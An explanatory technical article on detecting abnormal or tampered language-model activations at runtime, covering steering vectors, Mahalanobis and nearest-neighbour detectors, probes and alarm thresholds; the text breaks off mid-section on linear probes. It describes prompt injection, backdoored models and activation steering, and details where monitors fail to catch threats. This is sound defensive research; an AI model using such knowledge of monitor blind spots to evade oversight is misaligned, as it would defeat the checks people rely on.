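# Detecting anomalous or tampered activations in language models at runtime

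## What activations are and how they can be abnormal or altered

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which many papers call hidden states. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually much smaller program that reads these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. Google runs such monitors on its Gemini models and Anthropic on its Claude models, mainly to catch people trying to misuse the models.

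Monitoring activations adds little cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. The model being monitored has already computed its activations, so the only extra cost is the monitor's own computation. Monitoring activations may also catch tampering that a monitor reading only the prompt would miss, because someone can alter the activations directly without changing the prompt's text.

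### From text to activations

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one an ID number. The model looks up a vector for each ID, called the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has its own residual stream, a vector whose length stays the same from the first layer to the last. That length ranges from hundreds of numbers in a small model up to tens of thousands in a large one.

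The layers then take turns adding to it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention reads the residual streams at the current position and at earlier ones, and carries information from there to here. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Both write their results by addition, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses in one line:

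residual stream after layer ℓ = residual stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces 96,000 residual-stream vectors for a 1,000-token prompt before generating any text.

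Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever it writes stays there until a later layer actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues observe. A monitor at layer 30 can therefore pick up something that layer 5 wrote, and a vector that an outsider adds at layer 20 travels on through the layers above. The individual entries of an activation vector have no fixed meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Monitors therefore generally look for directions, which are patterns across all the entries, and pay little attention to any single entry.

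### Where and when a monitor can read

The designer of a monitor must choose which layer to read, at which token positions, and when to make a decision. Kramár and colleagues read one middle layer at every token of the prompt and decide before the model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also monitor the response, scoring each token as the model produces it, and they can concatenate the activations of several layers into one vector.

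The layer a monitor reads can determine whether there is anything to detect. If someone adds a vector at layer 28 of a 42-layer model, the activations at layer 20 for that token are unaffected. A monitor at layer 20 could detect the change only at later tokens, and only if the vector had altered the text the model generated.

A monitor that scores every token must also combine hundreds of scores into one decision. *GateWatch* (2026) warns that averaging them can dilute a useful signal that appears in only a few tokens in the middle of the text. Taking the highest score avoids this, but one outlier token can then cause a false alarm on a harmless conversation. Cunningham and colleagues compromise by averaging over a short sliding window of tokens.

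Reading activations during generation gives the monitor more evidence, but that evidence may come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested monitors on responses that degenerate into loops. On the Mistral model, the monitor caught 99% of these failures, but in more than half of them it gave no alarm before the loop began. On Llama and Apertus, the alarm usually came in time, though for Llama this did not hold on text from sources outside the monitor's training data. A late alarm is fine for keeping a record but may be worth very little for preventing the output.

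### Four causes of an abnormal activation

An unusual vector does not carry a label with its cause. At least four are possible, and they call for quite different responses.

- **An unfamiliar but harmless input.** The text is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data that the builders took as their reference for normal. Length alone can be enough. Kramár and colleagues found that one common type of monitor, trained on short prompts, raised too many alarms on long ones. Someone who pastes in a whole codebase and asks for a summary has done nothing wrong.
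- **An input crafted to cause harm.** In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read on a user's behalf. An assistant opens a web page to look up a train time, and the page contains a line telling it to send the user's files elsewhere.
- **A backdoor in the weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and keeps fixed afterwards. Suppose someone has tampered with the training of a coding model so that it writes sound code except when a certain project name appears, and then slips in a security flaw. The prompt looks ordinary and nobody touches the model while it runs.
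- **A vector added while the model runs.** Someone with access to the computation changes the activations themselves. The prompt might be a question about cooking, and the model drifts towards London because a vector standing for London has entered its residual stream.

In every case but the last, the activations follow from the text and the weights alone. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if the text fixes the activations, they hold no information that the text lacks, so an ideal reader of the text could always do at least as well as a monitor. Real readers are far from ideal, so checking activations may still be easier and take fewer resources. For a backdoor, the ideal reader would also have to know how the weights respond to the trigger, which is usually unknown. The argument no longer applies once someone adds a vector from outside, because two runs can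 then have the same prompt and different activations.

### The steering formula

Researchers call this kind of intervention activation steering, and it comes down to one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector that the model has computed at some layer and token position. The steering vector v has the same number of entries as h and points in the direction of the desired change, and the number α sets the strength of that change. The result, h' = h + αv, replaces h, and all later layers work from it. For example, with three entries instead of thousands, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 1) and α = 2, then h' = (2, 1, 2.5).

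The usual way to obtain v is to subtract average activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes the general method, which is to run the model on one set of prompts that show a trait and another set that do not, average the activations of each set, and take the difference. For single concepts, *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) takes the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about London" and subtracts the average over 152 neutral words. It adds the result at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the model. Mishra and colleagues define steering more broadly, as adding the same vector at every position. A monitor that checks only the last token would therefore receive rather different evidence in the two set-ups.

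The size of the change depends on both α and the length of v. Fonseca Rivera and Africa do not rescale the vectors they get by subtraction, and they try strengths from 0.5 to 16. An α of 4 could therefore make a small change with one vector and a very large change with another.

Steering can be used for research as well as for attacks. Safety researchers use it to bring out behaviour that a model does not ordinarily show. In concept injection, they add a vector for a concept to test whether the model detects it. Steering always requires access to the running model, which a member of the public using a chat window does not have.

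### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors output a score, where higher means more suspicious, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For example, five harmless cases might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four harmful ones 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 flags one of the five harmless cases, a false positive rate of 20%, and three of the four harmful ones, a recall of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 0.33 catches every harmful case but flags two of the five harmless ones.

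AUROC measures how well a detector separates harmful cases from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of harmful and harmless cases, and the harmful case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

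Papers often report AUROC, which can be misleading. Suppose the harmless case at 0.7 had scored 0.95 instead. The AUROC would fall only to 0.75, but any threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms would now miss every harmful case. Gao found a similar problem in a test where a monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but with the threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and considers the test too small to settle much. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. At the same nominal 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect, which is useful but well below what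 the AUROCs suggest.

A false positive rate also depends on whether false alarms are counted per check or per task. The difference is large for an agent that works for hours, because the monitor checks it many times. If each check of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten checks and about 64% over twenty.

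Real threats are also rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If 100 of a service's million daily requests are harmful, a monitor with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch all 100 but raise about 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore aim for much lower rates in deployed systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, or about 500 in a million.

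### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to block the model's answer, either before it starts or partway through. A false alarm then blocks a user who did nothing wrong, so blocking has to require strong evidence. Developers sometimes accept more false alarms anyway. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, knowingly blocking more harmless cybersecurity requests to be more confident of stopping the dangerous ones.

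Escalation, a gentler response than refusal, passes the flagged request to something slower and more accurate, either a larger model or a person. Because an alarm no longer means a refusal, many more false positives are acceptable at the first stage. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the monitor's score. Requests below the lower threshold go through, the system treats those above the upper one as attacks, and a full language model decides the rest. Consulting that model on about 8% of requests gave fewer errors than using either the monitor or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

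Some systems combine an activation monitor with a separate model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an activation monitor screens all traffic and escalates anything that appears related to cyberattacks. A separate model then evaluates the escalated traffic, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

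An operator can also let the output through and log the alarm for later review. Logging doesn't stop a bad output when it occurs, but it doesn't disrupt users, and it may be the only sensible use of a detector whose alarms are too often false to act on automatically.

Researchers have proposed four main ways for the monitor to compute its score. The first is to measure how far an activation lies from a reference set of normal ones, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the normal data spread in each direction. The second is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of known threats. The third, which is more recent, is to have the model itself report when something has interfered with its activations. The fourth, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to check whether the model produced its output by the same internal process it normally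 uses.

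## The case for flagging whatever lies far from normal

A detector trained on examples of attacks can learn only from attacks that somebody has already seen. Attackers keep inventing new ones, and a service with millions of users will encounter kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the training data. Examples of normal use are much easier to collect. A developer can record as many as storage allows, model what normal activations look like, and flag whatever lies far from them, without listing threats in advance. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fit their detectors to safe text alone, so the detectors aren't biased towards any particular category of harm.

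The same reasoning applies to tampering. Someone who steers a model can add a vector in any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no training set could cover every direction. A distance detector doesn't need a list of these directions. It works as long as the added vector moves the activation somewhere normal text rarely does.

Flagging activations that lie far from normal works only if threats move activations out of the normal region and the developer has mapped that region well enough to notice. The second condition is a concern because anomaly detectors that learn only from normal data have a poor record in high-dimensional spaces, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

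### The Mahalanobis detector step by step

The standard tool is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of the data's own spread. Building a detector with it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a trusted set, which is a collection of texts on which the developer takes the model to behave normally, and record the activations.
2. Pick a layer, and reduce the vectors at the many token positions to a single vector h per text, for example by averaging them or by keeping only the last. Researchers call this reduction pooling.
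3. Compute the mean μ, which is the average of these vectors, and the covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry of the vector, and the other cells record how strongly each pair of entries rises and falls together.
4. For each new text, compute h in the same way and then its squared distance from the mean, d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).
5. Compute the distance for some normal texts held back from step 3, and set the threshold so that it flags an acceptable share of them.

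Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, both averaging zero and varying independently, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 0.25. For the point (4, 0), d² = 4²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 4, so the distance is 2. For the point (0, 2), d² = 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16, so the distance is 4. The second point is half as far from the average in a straight line, but it is twice as abnormal by this measure because normal data hardly vary in that direction. A threshold of 3 would flag the second point but not the first.

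The off-diagonal cells of Σ matter when entries move together. Suppose two entries each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are at the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither has an unusual value in either entry. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5 and the second about 6.7, because the second breaks the pattern of the entries rising and falling together.

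The choice of layer affects which abnormalities the detector can pick up. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a detector of this kind at every layer of three small language models and checked whether it scored the unacceptable sentence in a pair as more anomalous than the acceptable one. The best layer was the ninth of twelve for BERT, the eleventh for RoBERTa and the sixth for XLNet, and accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer of all three. In the lower layers, the score mostly followed how rare the words were. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors raised the score from about layer 3 or 4, while mismatches of meaning, such as a house eating a sandwich, generally did so only from about layer 9. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which the customer serves the waitress, did not raise it at any layer. A safety monitor of this kind could therefore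 miss harmful requests, which can also consist of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

The method of pooling token scores also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues scored each token separately and got 83% accuracy by adding up the scores, compared with 77% by keeping only the highest. But their task was grammar, using pairs of short sentences. In a long conversation with a few bad tokens in the middle, keeping only the highest score could easily work better.

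A large part of the method's appeal is that its threshold depends on normal data alone. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) sets the threshold so that at least 80% of normal examples pass, on the grounds that even a well-made dataset contains outliers. A production monitor needs a far lower false-positive rate. If it is to flag 0.05% of harmless traffic, about the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its deployed system, only five of 10,000 held-out texts would lie above the threshold, which leaves few examples for estimating it. The rate also holds only as long as real traffic resembles the texts used to set the threshold.

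### Likelihood, and the trouble with covariance

The formula for d² comes from the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If normal activations follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ in D dimensions, the negative logarithm of the probability density at h is

−log p(h) = ½ d² + ½ D log(2π) + ½ log |Σ|

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The last two terms are the same for every h, so ranking activations by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are. If the activations do not follow a Gaussian, one can still compute the distance, but it no longer measures improbability. Li and colleagues knew of evidence that language-model activations sometimes depart from a Gaussian. They used one anyway because, for a given mean and covariance, it adds the fewest further assumptions.

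We can also compute the distance by rotating the space so that its axes line up with the directions in which the data vary independently. Then d² is the sum, over these directions, of the squared deviation divided by the variance. Small variances therefore produce large terms, as they did for the point (0, 2). In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that detection relied mostly on the small-variance directions, at least in an image classifier. Its activations had 512 dimensions, and the nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total. A distance computed from those nine alone separated normal pictures from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.88. The other 503 directions alone gave 0.94, as good as using all 512, even though they were nearly useless for telling one class of picture from another.

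However, small variances are also the hardest to estimate. The covariance computed from n examples can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions appear to have no variance, so step 4 would divide by zero. With somewhat more texts than dimensions, the calculation is possible, but the smallest variances are still underestimated, which inflates the distances of harmless new texts. Dropping the directions with the smallest variances or adding a small constant to every variance makes the numbers stable, but weakens the signal in the directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful.

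Collecting more data is a cleaner solution, and the amount needed is not enormous. For models with 768 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, or roughly 20 vectors per dimension at 15 tokens a sentence and one vector per token. A model with 4,096 dimensions would need about 80,000 texts for the same ratio if pooling leaves one vector per text. A company with live traffic can collect that many in an afternoon, but a researcher with a small, carefully checked trusted set may struggle. Ignoring the correlations between dimensions would greatly reduce the data needed, since it leaves only one variance per dimension to estimate, but it lowered accuracy from 83% to 75.5% in the same tests.

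### From image classifiers to text generators

Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced this distance as a detector for modern neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers, whose activations form a cluster for each class of picture. A single average would fall between the clusters, so they computed one mean per class and scored each picture by its distance from the nearest mean. They used one covariance matrix for all the classes so that every training picture contributed to the estimate.

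In one test, with the threshold set to let 95% of normal pictures through, the detector caught 96% of pictures of house numbers. ODIN, an earlier method that uses the classifier's output probabilities, caught 87%. The distance by itself caught only 55%, and two additions raised that to 96%. The first combined the distances from several layers, which carries over easily to language models. The second altered each picture very slightly in the direction that made it score as more normal. This has no simple counterpart for text, because text comes in separate tokens.

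Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the method to dialogue assistants. These assistants match each request to one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking the weather or sending a text message, and should reject anything outside the list. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on a dataset with 150 intents and measured each request's distance to the nearest intent's mean, which gave an AUROC of 0.984. When set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, the detector also flagged 6.8% of legitimate ones, compared with 11.6% for a detector that used the classifier's confidence.

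Fine-tuning helped make this possible by pulling the requests for each intent into a tight cluster and pushing the clusters apart. The detector still made mistakes close to those clusters. For example, it treated a request to read a friend's text message as normal because the assistant had an intent for sending text messages.

Such near misses led to the next change. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined abnormal pictures that closely resembled the normal ones. The two kinds differed in the 120 directions with the most variance. Both were spread about equally along the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their terms dominated the sum. Kamoi and Kobayashi saw the reverse. The two findings are compatible, since house numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles, and a grossly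 different input can affect directions that a subtly different one does not. This is a problem for a monitor because the best weighting of directions then depends on the kind of anomaly, which the developer shouldn't need to know.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

relative d² = d² from the nearest class − d² from the data as a whole

A direction that carries no information about class contributes almost the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one from the other nearly cancels it. On the same dataset of 150 intents, using BERT without fine-tuning, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the plain distance already reached 0.979 and the subtraction added nothing. General-purpose language models are closer to BERT without fine-tuning, since nobody has trained them to sort their inputs into a short list of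 classes.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) moved from classifiers to models that write text. One of their models, trained to summarise BBC news articles, sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. The model's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to its own output, was a poor way to catch such failures. It was lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on the BBC articles, and its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.42, worse than guessing.

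They averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens, separately for the article and for the summary, and fitted one Gaussian to each. With no classes available, they defined the relative distance against a Gaussian fitted to general web text. The results depended on how different the new text was:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.85 |
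| Distance, article activations | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance, article activations | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Distance, summary activations | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance, summary activations | 0.96 | 0.998 |

Nearly any method works on chat dialogues. On news from another publisher, the summary's activations were much more useful for detection than the article's, perhaps because a failed summary looks very different from a good one. In translation, the relative distance did worse than guessing on legal texts, with AUROCs below 0.4. Those texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so they may not have been abnormal by this measure.

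### When one bell curve does not fit

All these detectors summarise normal activations with a mean and a covariance, but real activations can depart from that summary, for example in their length. In a space with many dimensions, vectors drawn from a single Gaussian all have nearly the same length, for much the same reason that the total of a thousand dice rolls is nearly always close to 3,500. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the activations of many image models vary far more in length, both within and between classes. In those models the distance depended largely on length, so the detectors flagged long vectors whether or not they were abnormal and passed short ones. This is why earlier detectors missed blank and single-colour images, which produce small activations.

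Müller and Hein fix this by first dividing each activation by its length, so that only its direction matters. This consistently improved detection across 44 image models, though it did little for the few whose activation lengths were not a problem to begin with. They did not test language models. Dividing by length also discards information that could help detect tampering, since adding a large vector usually makes an activation longer. It usually changes the direction too, so some evidence would remain, but tampering that only lengthened the activation would become undetectable.

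A deeper objection is that normal text does not form one cluster. Translation, poetry and computer code may occupy quite separate regions, and a single average describes none of them. Suppose that normal activations fall into two equal groups along some direction, one centred on −10 and the other on +10, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. A detector that measures distance from the mean would rate an activation at 0 as perfectly normal, although no normal text has produced anything like it. Darrin and colleagues plotted the activations of translation models and found several groups of this kind. A classifier can handle such groups by giving each class its own mean, but as they point out, a text generator has no obvious classes.

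Nearest-neighbour detection avoids the problem by comparing each new activation directly with stored ones rather than with a summary of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stored the activation of every training picture, scaled to length 1, and scored a new picture by the distance from its activation to the k-th closest stored one, with k = 50 in one experiment. The detector would flag the activation at 0 in the example above because it would be far from all its neighbours. The method doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, and it works with any number of clusters.

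With thresholds that passed 95% of normal pictures, nearest neighbours missed an average of 29% of abnormal ones across five test sets, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the sets, missing as few as 6%, but it missed 68% and 84% on the other two. Nearest neighbours never missed more than 48%. That consistency is a good reason to use nearest neighbours to catch threats that nobody has foreseen, even though they are not always the best method. Their main drawback is storage, since for 200,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions the detector has to hold about 800 million numbers, compared with 17 million for a covariance matrix.

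Nearest-neighbour distance is less reliable when some clusters are tighter than others. Suppose activations for short factual questions lie about 0.1 apart and activations for poems about 2 apart. A new activation at a distance of 1 from the nearest factual questions is suspicious, while one at a distance of 2 from the nearest poems is ordinary, yet the second has the higher score. Local outlier factor, a general outlier-detection method from 2000, corrects for this. It estimates the density of stored points around the new activation and around each of its nearest neighbours, then divides the neighbours' average density by the new activation's. A score near 1 means the activation is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours. In the example, the suspicious activation would score about 10 and the poem about 1.

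The clusters may matter less in practice than the plots suggest. Li and colleagues replaced their single Gaussian with a mixture of up to 16, so that each could fit a different cluster. Accuracy rose from 83.0% with one Gaussian to 84.9% with eight, then fell to 82.7% with 16. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a single Gaussian fitted to all classes at once did as well as using a separate mean for each class. Their analysis suggests this may be because clusters differ mainly along the directions with the most variance, so an input that is abnormal mostly in the other directions stands out whichever cluster it belongs to.

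Chen and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison because they used current language models and tested for unsafe content. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model and recorded one activation for each, at the last token of the model's response. The unsafe examples were requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks of eight kinds.

Besides the standard methods, they tried detectors built around local clusters. These first pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites it as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. The detector then groups the safe examples into clusters and compares a new text with the nearest cluster, using a small subset of the features. Within a cluster of safe texts on Llama 3 8B, about 22 directions typically held 90% of the variance among the cluster's most active features,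 out of 16,384 features in all. That helps to explain why distance can work at all in such a large space. These averages cover the five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| Local clusters, one set of features for all | 0.904 | 47% |
| Local clusters, features learned for each | 0.909 | 62% |
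| Probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Allowing for clusters barely improves AUROC. It improves detection at a fixed false positive rate considerably on average, but not in every case. On Llama 3 8B, the single Gaussian beat the mixture on both measures. Dividing the data into clusters also brings back the covariance problem. If 200,000 texts are spread evenly over 100 clusters, each cluster has 2,000 texts, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of many models, so Chen and colleagues mostly avoid computing a covariance for each cluster. On a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, every method that used only safe data had an AUROC below 0.8.

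The probe did better because it had labelled unsafe examples to learn from. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the probe would detect a new type of attack, which is the case that matters for the argument.

The distance approach did much worse when Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources new to the detector. The AUROC of the simpler cluster detector fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning that the detector generally scored the unfamiliar harmless text and the ordinary safe text, taken together, higher than the unsafe text. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model. The adjustment used only 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, but this means the improved detector no longer learns from normal text alone.

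Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many safe examples their simpler method requires. Under certain assumptions, the error from estimating the cluster centres depends on how many features vary within a cluster, and only logarithmically on the total number of features. The theorem concerns how accurately one can learn the boundary of the normal region. As they note, no amount of structure in the safe data can establish whether unsafe text falls outside that boundary.

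### Learning the whole distribution

Gaussians, mixtures and clusters all assume the data has some shape. A neural network can instead learn the shape from the data. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, and called the result a Generative Latent Prior. They ran web text through two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained on one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of each.

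Training starts from a real activation z₀ and a vector of random noise ε, and blends them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The network takes the blend and t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the real activation to the noise. Once trained, it can be used to generate new, artificial activations by starting from pure noise and stepping backwards along the predicted directions. To predict well, the network must learn which activations are common and which are rare, and it can do this without the number of clusters being specified in advance.

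Luo and colleagues checked the quality of the artificial activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of vectors. Zero would be a perfect match, but even two sets of real activations differ slightly by chance, so the lowest realistic distance is above zero.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, real against real | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generative Latent Prior | 0.53 to 0.68 | 5.93 |
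| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The range for Llama 1B covers networks from 3.3 billion parameters (0.53) down to 0.5 billion (0.68). The sparse autoencoder had an easier task because it only had to reconstruct real activations, not generate new ones. On Llama 8B, the diffusion network's Fréchet distance is still more than twice the floor. Samples from an ordinary Gaussian with the right μ and Σ would also come close to the floor, so a low Fréchet distance cannot show that the network has learned anything that a Mahalanobis detector lacks.

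Another check went beyond means and covariances. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations from Llama 8B half and half with noise, used the network to remove the noise, and put the results back into the running language model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they substituted the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The cleaned-up activations were therefore close enough to real ones for the language model to work nearly as well as before.

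The network also improves predictably with size and training. Its loss L follows a power law in the amount of computation C, measured in arithmetic operations:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

The loss can never fall below 0.52, and every 60-fold increase in computation halves the remaining gap. The longest training run took only 5.6 days on one GPU, so training could be scaled up much further. However, the best network for Llama 1B is about three times the size of the language model, and running it as a monitor on every token would take more computation than generating the text. A developer would have to use a much smaller network, or reserve the large one for activations already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

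Luo and colleagues built the network mainly to make steered models write more fluently and to find interpretable features. They suggest it could also detect abnormal activations, but they report no test of this. In work on images, diffusion loss has been used to measure how typical a picture is, and a high loss on an activation might similarly mark it as abnormal.

In 2021, Ren and colleagues ran a small test of a similar idea on image features, replacing the Gaussian with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a distribution and can compute the probability density at any point. On the task with closely similar pictures, the flow had an AUROC of 0.761, barely above the plain Mahalanobis distance at 0.749. Subtracting a background score raised the flow to 0.783, while the same subtraction with Gaussians reached 0.810. Their flow had only one layer, so it is a weak stand-in for a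 diffusion network with billions of parameters. But earlier work had found that large generative models can assign high density to abnormal inputs, which is why Ren and colleagues tried subtracting a background score. A Generative Latent Prior used as an alarm may well need the same correction.

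## The case for training detectors on known threats

A distance detector measures deviation in every direction because a threat could appear in any of them. Normal activations also vary in all those directions, so the detector adds up thousands of harmless fluctuations along with any effect of the threat. If a developer knows which direction a threat takes, the detector can ignore the rest and detect a much weaker signal. A Gaussian model can be used to estimate how much weaker.

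### What knowing the direction is worth

Suppose normal activations follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and someone may have steered the model by adding αv. The developer knows v but doesn't know whether anyone has added it. The natural test is to ask how much more probable the activation h would be with the addition than without it. The logarithm of that ratio is

α vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½ α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v

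The second term is the same for every h, so ranking activations by this ratio is the same as ranking them by

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Engineers call s a matched filter, which radar receivers use to find echoes of a known shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other detector catches more steered activations at the same false positive rate.

On normal activations, s averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Steering raises the average to α vᵀΣ⁻¹v and leaves the spread as it was. Dividing the shift by the spread gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

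δ = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In the earlier two-entry example, the variances are 4 and 0.25, so adding 1.5 to the second entry gives δ = 1.5/0.5 = 3. Adding 1.5 to the first entry gives only 0.75 because normal data vary more there, and reaching 3 would require adding 6. A δ of about 3 is enough for a useful detector, which catches 91% of steered activations at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Now suppose the developer doesn't know v and uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², instead. In 4,096 dimensions, d² is the sum of 4,096 independent squared fluctuations. On normal activations, its mean is 4,096 and its standard deviation is √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. Steering raises the mean by δ². For δ = 3 that is 9, a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice. Raising d² by three standard deviations, or about 271, requires δ ≈ 16.5.

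| Detector | δ | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter | 3 | 0.98 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3 | 0.53 | 6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 16.5 | 0.98 | 90% |

Steering in an unknown direction has to be about five and a half times as strong for the distance detector to detect it as well as the matched filter detects steering in a known direction.

A developer will rarely know exactly which direction to look for, but may have a list of candidates. The detector can then run one filter per candidate and raise an alarm if any of them passes its threshold. Each extra filter adds another chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to rise, but they rise slowly. To match the false positive rate of a single filter at three standard deviations, a thousand filters need a threshold of about 4.7 and a million need about 6. Even a very long list is therefore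 much better than none, provided it includes the right direction.

Real detectors also show this advantage. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the trained probe caught about twice as much unsafe text as the Mahalanobis distance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors without labels by choosing individual feed-forward neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

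### How a linear probe learns its direction

For harmful requests, the direction v isn't known in advance, so a developer has to estimate it from examples. A linear probe is the simplest way to do this. If harmful and harmless activations formed two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ, the best direction would be Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the matched filter for the difference between the means.

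The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, collected in a vector w, and one extra number b. It computes a score called a logit and converts it into a probability of harm:

z = wᵀh + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

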